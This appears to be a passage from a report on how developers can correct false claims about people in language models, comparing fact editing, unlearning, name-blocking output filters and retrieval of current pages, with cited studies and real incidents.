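Developers can also try to change a single fact in a finished model with editing methods, which adjust selected parameters so that the model gives Valcombe's year of birth as 1969 instead of 1968. As Elbadry and colleagues point out, someone first has to identify the fact that needs changing. A complaint from Valcombe would identify the error in her year of birth, but nobody is likely to complain about most of the outdated facts in a model.

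An edit may also correct one fact without correcting others that follow from it. Phan and Nguyen describe tests for this. After an edit, a model might give 1969 when asked for Valcombe's year of birth but still calculate her age from 1968. A developer should therefore test the model on related questions, such as how old she was when she won the Penhallow Prize.

Sometimes the model has already learned the right answer, and adding it again may not fix the problem. Hossain and colleagues shifted a model's internal activity in the direction that a date in the question normally produces. The model then favored the newer office-holder in 29% to 62% of the cases they had already identified as conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% after a random shift of the same size. Adding a date to the question worked better.

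Editing works best when there is a correct value to put in, as there is for the year of birth but not for the false admission. A developer could try to teach the model that Valcombe "did not admit copying the novel", but that would give the model a new sentence linking her name to copying, and people who had never heard the rumour might then read about it in the model's account of her life.

Unlearning seems a better match because it aims to remove information. The term covers many methods, including further training that makes a model less likely to produce a particular text and instructions that stop it from repeating that text. Magnussen and Böhme argue that these methods can help with inaccurate personal data but can't solve the problem alone. It can be hard to find all the training text behind a claim. The methods also take a lot of computing, though less than full retraining, and they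 remove or suppress information without supplying the correct version.

They expect wrong facts, wrong places and outdated information to be fairly easy to handle through unlearning, and errors about someone's role or identity to be harder. Their opinion paper reviews other people's methods, so it doesn't measure how often unlearning succeeds.

Valcombe's case would be difficult because the true and false statements involve the same novelist and book, in almost the same words. The model should no longer state that she admitted copying the novel, but it should still be able to report that a former student accused her of copying and that she denies it. If unlearning went too far, the model might lose her denial along with the false report of an admission, or lose *The Assessor's Daughter* altogether. The developer would have to test for these losses as well as for the false claim.

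### Blocking a name

The quickest remedy is an output filter, a separate program that checks an answer before the user gets it. If the answer contains a blocked name, the program stops it or replaces it with a refusal. Filters are inexpensive and can start working within minutes of a complaint. They don't change the model, so it can still produce the false claim if someone turns the filter off or uses the model through another service that lacks it.

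Microsoft used a filter of this kind after Copilot falsely attributed to the court reporter Martin Bernklau the crimes of people whose trials he had covered. A reader who then asked Copilot for his articles, or an editor who asked about him before hiring him, would get no answer. Magnussen and Böhme argue that this could harm a journalist's income and reputation. They also point out that it takes away his control over how he is described, which data protection law is partly meant to secure. The right to rectification entitles a person to have false information corrected, and blocking the name does not do that.

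A filter on Valcombe's name would have the same effect on her. A user who asked for the author of *Nine Winters* would get a refusal, and so would one who asked for a list of Penhallow Prize winners, if her name was on it. A filter that matches only the name would also block answers about anyone else called Nerys Valcombe.

Blocking all answers that mention a name does much less harm when the person is private, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, because few strangers have a good reason to ask about him. For someone with a public career, a developer could use a narrower filter that stops an answer only if it combines the name with the false claim, but this is harder to build. A filter that looks for "admitted copying" would miss "confessed to plagiarism", and one that looks for any mention of copying would also block the accurate account of the dispute.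 A second model could check the meaning instead of matching words, but someone would still have to report the false claim first. A narrow filter makes most sense as a temporary measure while the developer prepares a better fix.

### Looking up the current page

Of these remedies, only retrieval can use an editor's correction the same day without anyone changing the model. It works only if the system looks up the page, finds the current version, and follows it instead of what the model learned in training.

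AI systems that can search the web don't always do so. ChatGPT could already search when it named the wrong pope. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returns the current date but didn't tell them to use it. With reasoning turned off, five of the models never used the tool, and the sixth gave the old province each time it used it. Developers could avoid some of these failures by requiring a search for every question about a living person, although answers would be slower and cost more.

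When a model does receive a page that contradicts what it learned in training, it usually follows the page, as Wang and Song's labelling test suggested. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models, none of which had learned about the Vietnamese reform, a passage describing the new arrangement. The models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly, and 2% to 19% of their answers were outdated.

Results were worse when the models received old and new passages together, as could happen if a search returned Valcombe's current entry and a stale copy. Between 14% and 30% of the small models' answers were outdated. Adding dates to the passages reduced this share by at most four percentage points. For five models that had already learned about the reform, at most 5% of answers were outdated. Most of those models were also more capable, so the experiment can't show how much their prior knowledge helped.

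The same readiness to follow a page is a weakness when the page is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes tests in which the supplied text contained an error, such as placing Melbourne in Western Australia. For one model, a method that also drew on the model's own knowledge raised accuracy by 76 to 96 percentage points, so without the method the model must have been right less than a quarter of the time. A model like this would have repeated the false sentence about Valcombe throughout the eight months it was on her page, even if it had learned the truth in training. According to the paper, the method should be used with care for facts that change over time, because the model's knowledge may be out of date.

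A little evidence comes from chatbots in ordinary use. The charity Full Fact asked several of them about AI-generated pictures of Earth, before and after it published an article explaining that the pictures weren't real. Afterwards, Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers that drew on the article, but two other Gemini models were still wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Neither exercise tested corrections to biographies.

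Deletions are a problem for retrieval too. If someone asks whether Valcombe returned the prize money, the corrected page doesn't contain the answer, and the model may fall back on what it learned from the old snapshot. One of Wang and Song's three models sometimes did this when a text left out an occupation. A developer could instruct the model to make no claim about a living person's conduct unless a retrieved page supports it. The model would then accurately reply that it has found no report of Valcombe returning the money, even if nobody has published a denial.
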